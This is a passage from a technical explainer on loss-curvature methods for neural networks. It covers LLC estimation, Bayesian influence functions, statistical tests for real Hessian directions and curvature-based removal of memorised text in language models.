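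A short chain also acts like a stronger pull toward the trained weights, much as stopping a solver early acts like damping. In their main experiments, Cullen and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5 and 700 steps per chain. With these settings, a chain takes about 4,000 steps to lose most of its dependence on its starting point along a flat direction. After 700 steps, the samples have only about 30 percent of the intended variance in that direction.

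The pull also makes the estimate depend on the scale of the weights, though the LLC itself does not. The rescaled networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) from the discussion of sharpness both have an LLC of 1/2, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, their estimates would be about 0.08 and 0.45.

### Checks against known values

Mathematicians have exact LLC formulas for only a few kinds of model, including deep networks with linear units. Cullen and colleagues derived one for two-layer networks that square their hidden activations and learn addition modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, a typical solution has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. In trained networks, the estimated LLC grew linearly with p and with K, as the formula predicts.

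This checks the trend but not the size of the estimates, since a sampler whose estimates were all off by the same constant factor would also pass. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. With nβ = 30, an estimate that large would require an average excess loss of about 2,700. A network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of about 0.5. Cullen and colleagues therefore interpret the absolute values only up to an unknown scale.

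Changes in the estimate can still be informative. These networks show grokking, meaning they fit the training data early but generalise only much later. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although the sampler used only training data. The Hessian trace followed a similar course until accuracy levelled off, then rose while the LLC kept falling.

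Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was using fewer directions in weight space while the remaining ones became sharper. This could happen with a purely quadratic loss, without a term as unusual as u²v². Suppose 100 directions with curvature 1 become 50 directions with curvature 4. The trace doubles from 100 to 200, but at these sampler settings the LLC given by the quadratic formula falls from 43 to 24. The full Hessian spectrum would also show the change to fewer, sharper directions.

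### Removing mini-batch noise

The usual estimate assumes that w* is at a minimum. In mid-training, the samples can have a lower loss than w*, which makes the estimate negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, obtained −3,161 for small digit classifiers after one epoch. Cai therefore uses an alternative that Imai proposed in 2019:

LLC ≈ (nβ)² × variance of the loss across the sampled weights

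For the loss u², this also gives 1/2. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so this version can be computed without knowing the loss at the minimum. But the measured loss also varies between batches at the same weights, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies that noise.

Cai separates the two sources of variation by averaging the loss over N fresh batches at every sampled setting of the weights. The variance between batches at the same weights, divided by N, estimates the noise variance left in each average. Cai subtracts this from the variance of the averages across different weights. For example, if the averages have a variance of 0.0010 and 64 batches at the same weights have a variance of 0.0384, the noise accounts for 0.0384/64 = 0.0006. The remaining 0.0004 is due to the weights. The correction for retraining noise in the LDS uses the same subtraction.

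Cai proves that the corrected variance is right on average for the weights the sampler visited, provided the evaluation batches do not influence the sampler's path. Cai also tested it on two toy losses, both with a true LLC of 1/2, using nβ = 10,000, N = 64 and artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.002.

| Estimate | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average noiseless loss above the true minimum | 0.53 | 0.40 |
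| Average loss above the lowest noisy loss | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw variance | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Corrected variance | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Expected variance estimate without batch noise | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The noise adds about 6.25 to the raw variance estimate, and the correction removes nearly all of it. The expected values in the last row still differ from 1/2, because the step size is finite for u² and the logarithm changes slowly for u²v². Replacing negative estimates with zero can also bias the result. With only two batches per setting of the weights, the average for u²v² was 1.83.

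Cai next tracked five small fully connected networks through 100 epochs of training on MNIST, evaluating 512 batches of 64 images at each sampled setting.

| Epoch | Raw variance estimate | Share due to batch noise | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

The raw estimate fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every network. The corrected estimate reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28 to 39 percent. The falling noise had hidden this rise. The 512 batches contain 32,768 images, so using all 60,000 training images would have less than doubled the evaluation work and removed the batch noise entirely. The correction is therefore most useful for much larger data sets.

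The correction leaves errors from the sampler's step size, short chains and noisy gradients, and the corrected estimate still depends on the pull. Cai repeated the measurements with the allowed radius, 1/√γ, at half, twice and four times its main value. At epoch 40, the corrected estimate ranged from 65 at the smallest radius to 840 at the largest. The estimate fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, so this pattern depends less on the radius than the values do.

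The slope of the loss also contributes. For a loss with constant gradient g and no curvature, the variance formula still gives (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. When Cai subtracted the slope's contribution to the loss change, the corrected estimate rose after epoch 40 in only two of the five networks at the main radius. The rebound in the measured variance is reproducible, but it is weak evidence that the LLC itself rose.

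### Influence from a covariance

Bayesian influence functions use the same kind of sampler to estimate the effect of a training example. Giving example z slightly more weight makes settings of the weights with a high loss on z less likely. If an output f tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Removing z has the opposite effect, which to first order is

change in average f ≈ Cov(ℓ(z, w), f(w))

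where the covariance is over the sampled weights. The calculation requires no Hessian.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* derives the link to ordinary influence functions from a Gaussian approximation. Near a minimum, with nβ = n, the sampled weights have covariance (nH + γI)⁻¹. If the loss on z and the output both change linearly over this region, the covariance becomes

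(1/n) · ∇f(w*)ᵀ (H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*)

This is the damped influence function with λ = γ/n. In the two-weight model with four examples, γ = 2 gives the same predictions as a damping of 0.5 did. When the loss and output are not linear, the covariance also includes higher-order terms that the usual formula omits.

Avoiding the inverse removes inversion bias and the structural errors of K-FAC and EK-FAC, but the covariance has its own sampling noise. For two nearly unrelated losses, 2,000 independent draws estimate the correlation with a standard error of about 0.02, which can hide a weak influence. Successive draws from a chain are not independent, so the real error is larger. The number of draws also limits the rank of the table of scores. An experiment on CIFAR-10 used 400 draws to compute scores between up to 47,500 training images and 10,000 test images, so its table has a rank of at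 most 399.

A weaker pull would keep more information from flat directions, but the sampler would need more steps. Along a direction with curvature μ, the effect of the starting point takes about 2/[η(nβμ + γ)] steps to fade. LiSSA slows down in the same way. Sampling therefore retains much of the difficulty of inverting a nearly flat Hessian.

### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

On CIFAR-10, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports an LDS similar to EK-FAC's for ResNet-9, a network with about 2 million weights. The sampled scores did slightly better with small sets of training images and slightly worse with large ones. Both methods beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity.

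The comparison has some weaknesses. EK-FAC used damping of only 10⁻⁸, and other studies found that more damping can raise its LDS substantially. The paper's LDS formula also correlates predictions with losses across test images within each subset, instead of across subsets for each test image. A method could therefore raise its score by predicting which images are generally hard.

The sampled scores did worse in a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Their LDS was 0.110 even after a wide search over sampler settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The settings, γ = 50,000 and nβ = 800, correspond to damping of 62.5. If that exceeds most of the curvature, perfect sampling should give scores close to those from gradient similarity, so the lower LDS suggests substantial sampling error. The sampler also varied only the attention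 weights and may have rescaled each weight's steps, both of which may have lowered the LDS.

Whether sampling or EK-FAC is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of queries. EK-FAC was about five times faster for ResNet-9. For the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion weights, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. However, that test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries, so the time EK-FAC spent on its initial fit was spread over few scores. Sampling must evaluate every training and query example at every draw, which becomes slow for large datasets. The speed test also included no retraining, so it does not show that the faster scores were accurate.

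### Influence during training

Because the covariance does not require a minimum, researchers can also compute it at intermediate checkpoints. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that influence can peak or change sign when a network moves from one solution to another. If the sampled weights are split between two solutions, with shares p and 1 − p, the covariance of two examples' losses gains an extra term:

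p(1 − p) × (change in the first loss) × (change in the second loss)

Suppose the two losses differ between the solutions by 0.8 and 0.4. The extra term is 0.08 when the samples are split evenly between the solutions, but only 0.003 when one solution has 99 percent of them.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. Early in training, the "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example hurt its performance on sparrows. Leave-one-out retraining showed a similar pattern over time. Removing an example only during its period of peak influence also changed the loss more than removing it at other times. These checks are good evidence that an example's influence really does change during training in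 this network. Damped influence functions also showed the changes, so detecting them did not require sampling.

In Pythia language models, the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to change after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. This timing matches earlier findings on when the models develop a circuit for copying such patterns. The cause of the peak is less certain. A sampler with a strong pull toward the trained weights may never reach a second solution, so the extra term would not appear. A strong pull also brings the covariance close to plain gradient similarity, so a peak can come from changes in the gradients. Lee and colleagues used correlations for the language models, which removes the effect of gradient size but not of gradient direction. Computing gradient similarity at the same checkpoints would show how much the sampler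 adds to the peak.

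## How can a study tell a real direction from noise?

A study can check whether the loss still curves along the direction on examples that weren't used to find it, and whether the direction's curvature stands out from a spectrum that contains only noise. Passing both tests shows that the curvature exists, but not that it matters to the network's behaviour. To test that, a study has to change the weights along the direction and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions.

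### Measure the curvature on new examples

The test that needs the least computation splits the data into two parts, A and B. The study computes the leading eigenvector v from A, then measures the curvature vᵀHv with B's Hessian. Because v was computed without B, the result equals, on average, the population curvature along v. *Estimating Graph Dimension with Cross-validated Eigenvalues* (Chen, Roch et al., 2021) uses such a split to remove the upward bias of the leading eigenvalues.

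The table uses the earlier example with 100,000 dimensions, 1,000 examples in A, and a true curvature of 1 in every direction except at most one.

| True curvature of the one real direction | Largest eigenvalue from A | Curvature of the same vector on B |
|---|---|---|
| No such direction | 121 | 1 |
| 10 | 121 | 1 |
| 21 | 126 | 3.5 |
| 101 | 202 | 51 |
| 901 | 1,001 | 811 |

The test works in the first row, where an apparent curvature of 121 falls to 1. The second row shows the test's main limit. A real direction exists there, but v misses it because of the noise in A, so measuring the curvature along v on B can't reveal it. A low value on B is therefore evidence against v, but not evidence that no real direction exists.

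B also understates the strength of the directions that A does find, because v is only partly aligned with them. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Online Estimation of Spiked Eigenvalues with Adaptive Weighting*, give a formula for this. If the real direction's curvature exceeds a background of 1 by s, and A has c dimensions per example, then B gives about

s(s + 1)/(s + c)

For s = 20 and c = 100, this is 3.5. Solving for s corrects this to the true curvature of 21. But if v is pure noise, B gives a curvature of 1, and the same correction raises it to 11. A study should therefore apply the correction only to directions that have already passed the test.

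Chen and colleagues tried the split on a simulated social network with 2,560 people in 128 groups. The ordinary eigenvalues declined with no visible break. The held-out values showed that only about the first 60 eigenvectors tracked real groups, so more than half of the true dimensions were undetectable. They held out only 10 percent of the connections, which makes sense because estimating the value along a known direction takes far less data than finding the direction. In the example above, 100 held-out examples would be enough to measure the curvature along v to within about 14 percent. Chen and colleagues also warn that the result applies only to the vector computed from A, because recomputing the eigenvectors from all the data can rotate them or change their order.

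The two parts must be independent, which is harder to arrange for text than for images. Passages from the same document share names and phrasing, so a study should put each document entirely in A or B. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner planned such a split for a language model with 67 million weights, but the shuffled training text had no document labels, so Mayner had to split it by sequence instead.

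To support claims about the population, B must also contain examples the network never trained on, since training may have flattened the loss around the examples it used. Claims about the training-loss Hessian need no split. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that this matrix is an exact quantity, so a study can measure the curvature along v on the whole training set. If A and B together were the training set in the first row, that curvature would be 61, the average of 121 and 1, although the population curvature is 1.

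A few unusual examples in B can still distort the result. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, use a participation ratio that can detect this:

(Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along the direction. The ratio is 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if one example contributes all the curvature. With 1,000 examples, a ratio near 0.001 means almost all the measured curvature comes from one example.

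### Compare the spectrum with pure noise

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, estimates what the spectrum would look like without any shared structure. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of 20 ways to count components in which it and its variants did best. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the steps. For an empirical Fisher matrix, they would be:

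1. Put the per-example gradients in a table with one row per example and one column per weight, and subtract each column's average.
2. Shuffle every column separately. Each weight keeps its own spread of gradients, but the relations between weights disappear.
3. Repeat the shuffle 19 times and record the singular values, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues.
4. Accept the largest real singular value if it beats the largest from all 19 shuffles, then compare the second with the second, and stop at the first failure.

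Without any structure, the real value would come out on top about one time in 20.

This test can miss real directions when another is very strong, which matters for Hessians with a few very large outliers. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 1,000 weights, with a background curvature of 1, so noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 4. Suppose also that one real direction has a curvature of 1,001, spread evenly over the weights. Shuffling breaks up this direction but leaves its variance in the columns, which doubles the estimated noise limit to 8. A second real direction with a curvature of 5 would have an estimated eigenvalue of about 6.25, so the test would miss it even though it is well above the true limit of 4. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove the strong component before estimating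 the noise again.

Shuffling can also make the test too lenient. Weights in the same layer share inputs, so their gradients are correlated even when no single direction stands out. The real bulk is then wider than the shuffled one, so its upper edge looks like outliers. *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations* (2016) informally proposes estimating the noise spectrum from one random part of the data and testing for components in the rest.

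The full Hessian has no table of gradients to shuffle, so a study can instead split the data into two equal halves and compute (H_A − H_B)/2. Subtracting cancels the population curvature but leaves noise with the same variance as in the average, (H_A + H_B)/2. If an eigenvalue of the average lies far outside the range of the difference's eigenvalues, its eigenvector is a candidate for a real direction. The cancellation is imperfect where curvature varies a lot between examples, so strong directions leave some residue in the difference.

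Noise comparisons are equally useful for checking how a study later uses its directions. Mayner tested whether Fisher-based similarity could group weight components by mechanism in 20 small networks whose mechanisms were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored −0.01, no better than a shuffled control. Without that control, a researcher could easily have mistaken its groups for real mechanisms. K-FAC scored 0.25, and checking which components were active together scored 0.99. Fisher similarity does not always fail, since it scored 0.36 on an artificial benchmark where joint activity carried no information.

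### Plan the sample size

If the noise scale σ shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, a pilot study can estimate how many examples a direction requires. Let σ₀ be the noise scale with n₀ examples, s the direction's true strength, and θ the largest acceptable angle between the estimate and the truth. The threshold model then gives

n = n₀ (σ₀/s)² / sin²θ

If a direction's curvature is half the noise scale with 1,000 examples, it takes more than 4,000 examples for the direction to appear at all, and 16,000 for the estimated direction to come within 30 degrees of the true one. The table compares this with the sampling model for outer products, using 100,000 dimensions and one direction ten times as curved as the rest.

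| Goal | Symmetric noise, s = σ₀/2 at 1,000 examples | Outer products, curvature 10 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An outlier appears | 4,000 | 1,235 |
| Within 45° | 8,000 | 13,600 |
| Within 30° | 16,000 | 38,300 |
| Within 10° | 133,000 | 398,000 |

In the first model, estimating the direction to within 30 degrees takes 4 times as much data as making the outlier visible, while in the second it takes 31 times as much. A study of a Gauss-Newton matrix that used the simpler rule could therefore collect far too little data. These counts include only the examples used to find the direction, so the study would need additional held-out examples.

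A researcher can estimate σ₀ from the pilot, since the largest eigenvalue of the difference matrix is about 2σ₀ under symmetric noise. The pilot can't provide an estimate of s for a direction it fails to detect, so the researcher has to decide in advance what strength would be worth finding, as in a power calculation for a medical trial. Running the pilot at several sample sizes is also worthwhile, because the fits by Baskerville and colleagues generally did not give the square-root rate.

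### Report spaces, and shrink the eigenvalues

Comparing the eigenvectors from two halves of the data gives a rough estimate of their error. If each vector is at an angle θ from the truth and the errors are independent, the cosine between the two vectors is about cos²θ. A cosine of 0.75 suggests that each is 30 degrees off. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.82 between directions fitted to two halves of a data set. These are directions in a language model's activations, not Hessian eigenvectors, but by the same reasoning each would be about 25 degrees from the truth. This comparison cannot detect a bias that both halves share, so the estimated angle is a lower limit on the error.

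*Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) notes that where eigenvalues lie close together, single directions can rotate or swap places within a stable subspace. Studies should therefore report the subspace and its principal angles. Overlap by chance grows with the subspace's dimension, so a larger subspace isn't automatically a better finding. For two random k-dimensional subspaces among d weights, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d. This is negligible for nine directions among millions of weights, but 10 percent for 45 directions in a layer of 450 weights.

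Eigenvalue shrinkage addresses a separate problem, which is that estimation noise makes the leading eigenvalues too large. It keeps the estimated eigenvectors and replaces their eigenvalues with more moderate ones. Chen and colleagues report a result, which they credit to Lam, that using the population curvature along each estimated eigenvector minimizes the total squared error in the matrix entries. Held-out data provide an estimate of this curvature.

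In the row of the first table with a true curvature of 21, shrinkage would replace the estimate of 126 with 3.5. It would not use 21 because the estimated vector is 69 degrees from the real direction, so assigning 21 to that vector would put most of the curvature in the wrong place.

The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how the matrix will be used. An influence function uses the inverse, and inverting the shrunken eigenvalue of 3.5 gives a coefficient of 0.29 along this vector, which understates the response by a factor of three. The best coefficient for the inverse is 0.88, because seven eighths of the vector's squared length lies where the true curvature is 1. Adjusting the eigenvalue does not correct the error in the vector's direction.

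### Choose a fair control for interventions

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, a study can move the weights along it or remove their component in that direction. Either change could affect behaviour just because it is large, so the usual control is a change of the same length in a random direction.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared a targeted correction with random pushes in 72 cases where an altered input made a language model fail. Pushing the model's activations halfway back towards their values on the original input repaired 51.4 percent of the failures. Random pushes of equal length repaired 2.8 percent, and random pushes at right angles to the correction repaired 1.6 percent. The direction clearly mattered, but each correction came from that case's own original input, so the result does not establish that all the cases share one direction.

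A control also has to be strong enough to affect the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction from the activations left the behaviour under study almost unchanged, but changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other. These wording changes rule out the possibility that the control was too weak to have any effect.

In weight space, random directions of equal length are usually too weak a control. The earlier matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and a million of 0.001. A step of 0.1 along the outlier direction raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step in a random direction raises it by about 0.000006. Almost any curved direction, even a badly estimated one, would raise the loss more than a random direction does.

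A stricter control raises the loss or changes the outputs by the same amount as the direction being tested. In this example, a random step would have to be about 300 times longer to raise the loss equally, and the quadratic approximation might not hold over that distance. Other curved directions, such as the differences between class-average gradients, are more practical comparisons. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives a useful scale for choosing them. It computes the Fisher curvature of a weight change exactly, without perturbing the weights, and divides it by the average curvature over random directions.

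Experiments that remove a direction from the weight vector also need a matched control. A random direction accounts for almost none of the vector's length, so removing it has almost no effect. The control should remove random components with the same total length as the components being tested.

### An example: removing memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used curvature to separate memorised text from general abilities in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). A single memorised example often has sharp curvature, but different examples are sharp in different directions. Averaging over many examples makes those directions look flat, while directions that many inputs share stay curved. If this is right, removing the flat components should damage memorisation most.

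One study computed K-FAC's activation and gradient matrices from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Each component of a weight matrix pairs one eigenvector of the activation matrix with one of the gradient matrix, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. In three of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-weight model, the study kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

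The table shows how often the model still reproduced memorised text exactly. A training passage counted as reproduced if the model got 48 tokens in a row correct, and a historical quotation counted if it got 8. Balanced Subnet is an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete. The singular-value edit removes the smallest singular components of the weights without using curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

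| Edit of the 7-billion-weight model | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of the original score on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 percent on questions with the source text supplied, 74 to 86 percent on facts recalled from memory, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

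The edit plainly works, but the 7-billion-weight results are weak evidence that curvature is the reason. The singular-value edit did about equally well, and with only 512 quotations, the gap of 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance. Curvature had a clearer advantage in two other models. In the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, 27.7 percent of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6 percent survived the singular-value edit. In an image classifier trained with 10 percent wrong labels, both edits cut recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but K-FAC restored the correct label for 66.5 percent of those images, compared with 58.9 percent for the singular-value edit.

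Merullo and colleagues do not report a control that removes random components of equal size. This control matters because even slight general damage to a model can disrupt exact recall. If an edit made each token wrong just 5 percent of the time, only 9 percent of 48-token passages would survive. General damage is a less likely explanation for the quotations. Their 16 percent survival rate over 8 tokens implies an error rate of about 20 percent per token, and Balanced Subnet left 60 percent of them intact at a similar perplexity.

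A method that beats a singular-value edit may still not beat a random one. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compared ways to remove a fifth of the directions in the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into token scores. Removing the smallest singular directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random ones. Removing directions chosen by a curvature measure raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal, which supports using curvature.

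### How stable are the components?

Merullo and colleagues also report no comparison of components from separate samples. K-FAC makes the sampling problem much smaller than it would be for a full curvature matrix. Each edited matrix in the 7-billion-weight model has about 45 million weights, but K-FAC needs only one matrix with 4,096 rows and another with 11,008. If the larger matrix's true eigenvalues were all equal, estimates from 20 million independent tokens would spread about 5 percent above and below the true value. However, the tokens came in sequences of 512. If each sequence counted as one independent example, the estimates would range from 0.22 to 2.3 times the true value. The actual spread lies somewhere between these two. For the image classifier, which used one position from each of 10,000 images, the spread would be close to the wider range.

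The edit can tolerate some of this noise because it removes a whole band of the spectrum, so the order of components within the band doesn't matter. Merullo and colleagues make a similar point about numerical errors in the smallest eigenvalues. The results support a claim about low-curvature components as a group, but not about any one of them. Researchers could test the claim about the group directly by building K-FAC from two separate sets of documents and comparing the retained spaces and the edited models.

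Bernstein and colleagues applied the same idea with exact Fisher matrices for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, so the network could only memorise them. Keeping about 45 leading directions in the first layer preserved nearly all accuracy on real images but less than 30 percent on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no choice of how many directions to keep separated them. Their controls included projection onto a random basis, a kind of comparison the language-model study lacked.

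The separation also depended on the data used to compute the curvature. In a second experiment, 10 percent of the training labels were wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues computed the curvature from only correctly labelled images and edited all the layers, the leading directions favoured the real task. That advantage disappeared when they used a sample of the full training set, although some single layers still showed it. Comparing two random halves of the same data would not reveal this dependence, because both halves contain the same mixture of correct and wrong labels. A study should therefore also recompute its directions on data with a different composition.

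### What interventions cannot show

A behavioural effect does not prove that a direction is a Hessian eigenvector, and this applies to the class-balancing edits of Vigna and Bontemps. A missing effect is also inconclusive if the estimated direction is far from the real one or if other weights compensate. Removing low-curvature components can discard useful features along with noise. In a linear model that Bernstein and colleagues solved exactly, real features below the detection threshold mix with the noise directions, so an edit can't remove one without the other.

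Curvature describes small changes around the trained weights, but deleting many components moves the weights a long way. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open why a local measure predicts the result so well. An edit can also succeed without removing the information. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they do not claim to have erased the memories.

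Changing the weights also doesn't show where a direction came from, but a study can test this by changing the data. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks after shifting 50 of them far from their class average along a shared line. The average gradient of those 50 images aligned almost perfectly with the leading Hessian eigenvector. When they shifted the same images equally far in random directions, the alignment collapsed. Half a percent of the training set had therefore determined the network's most curved direction, and only because those images differed from the rest in the same way.
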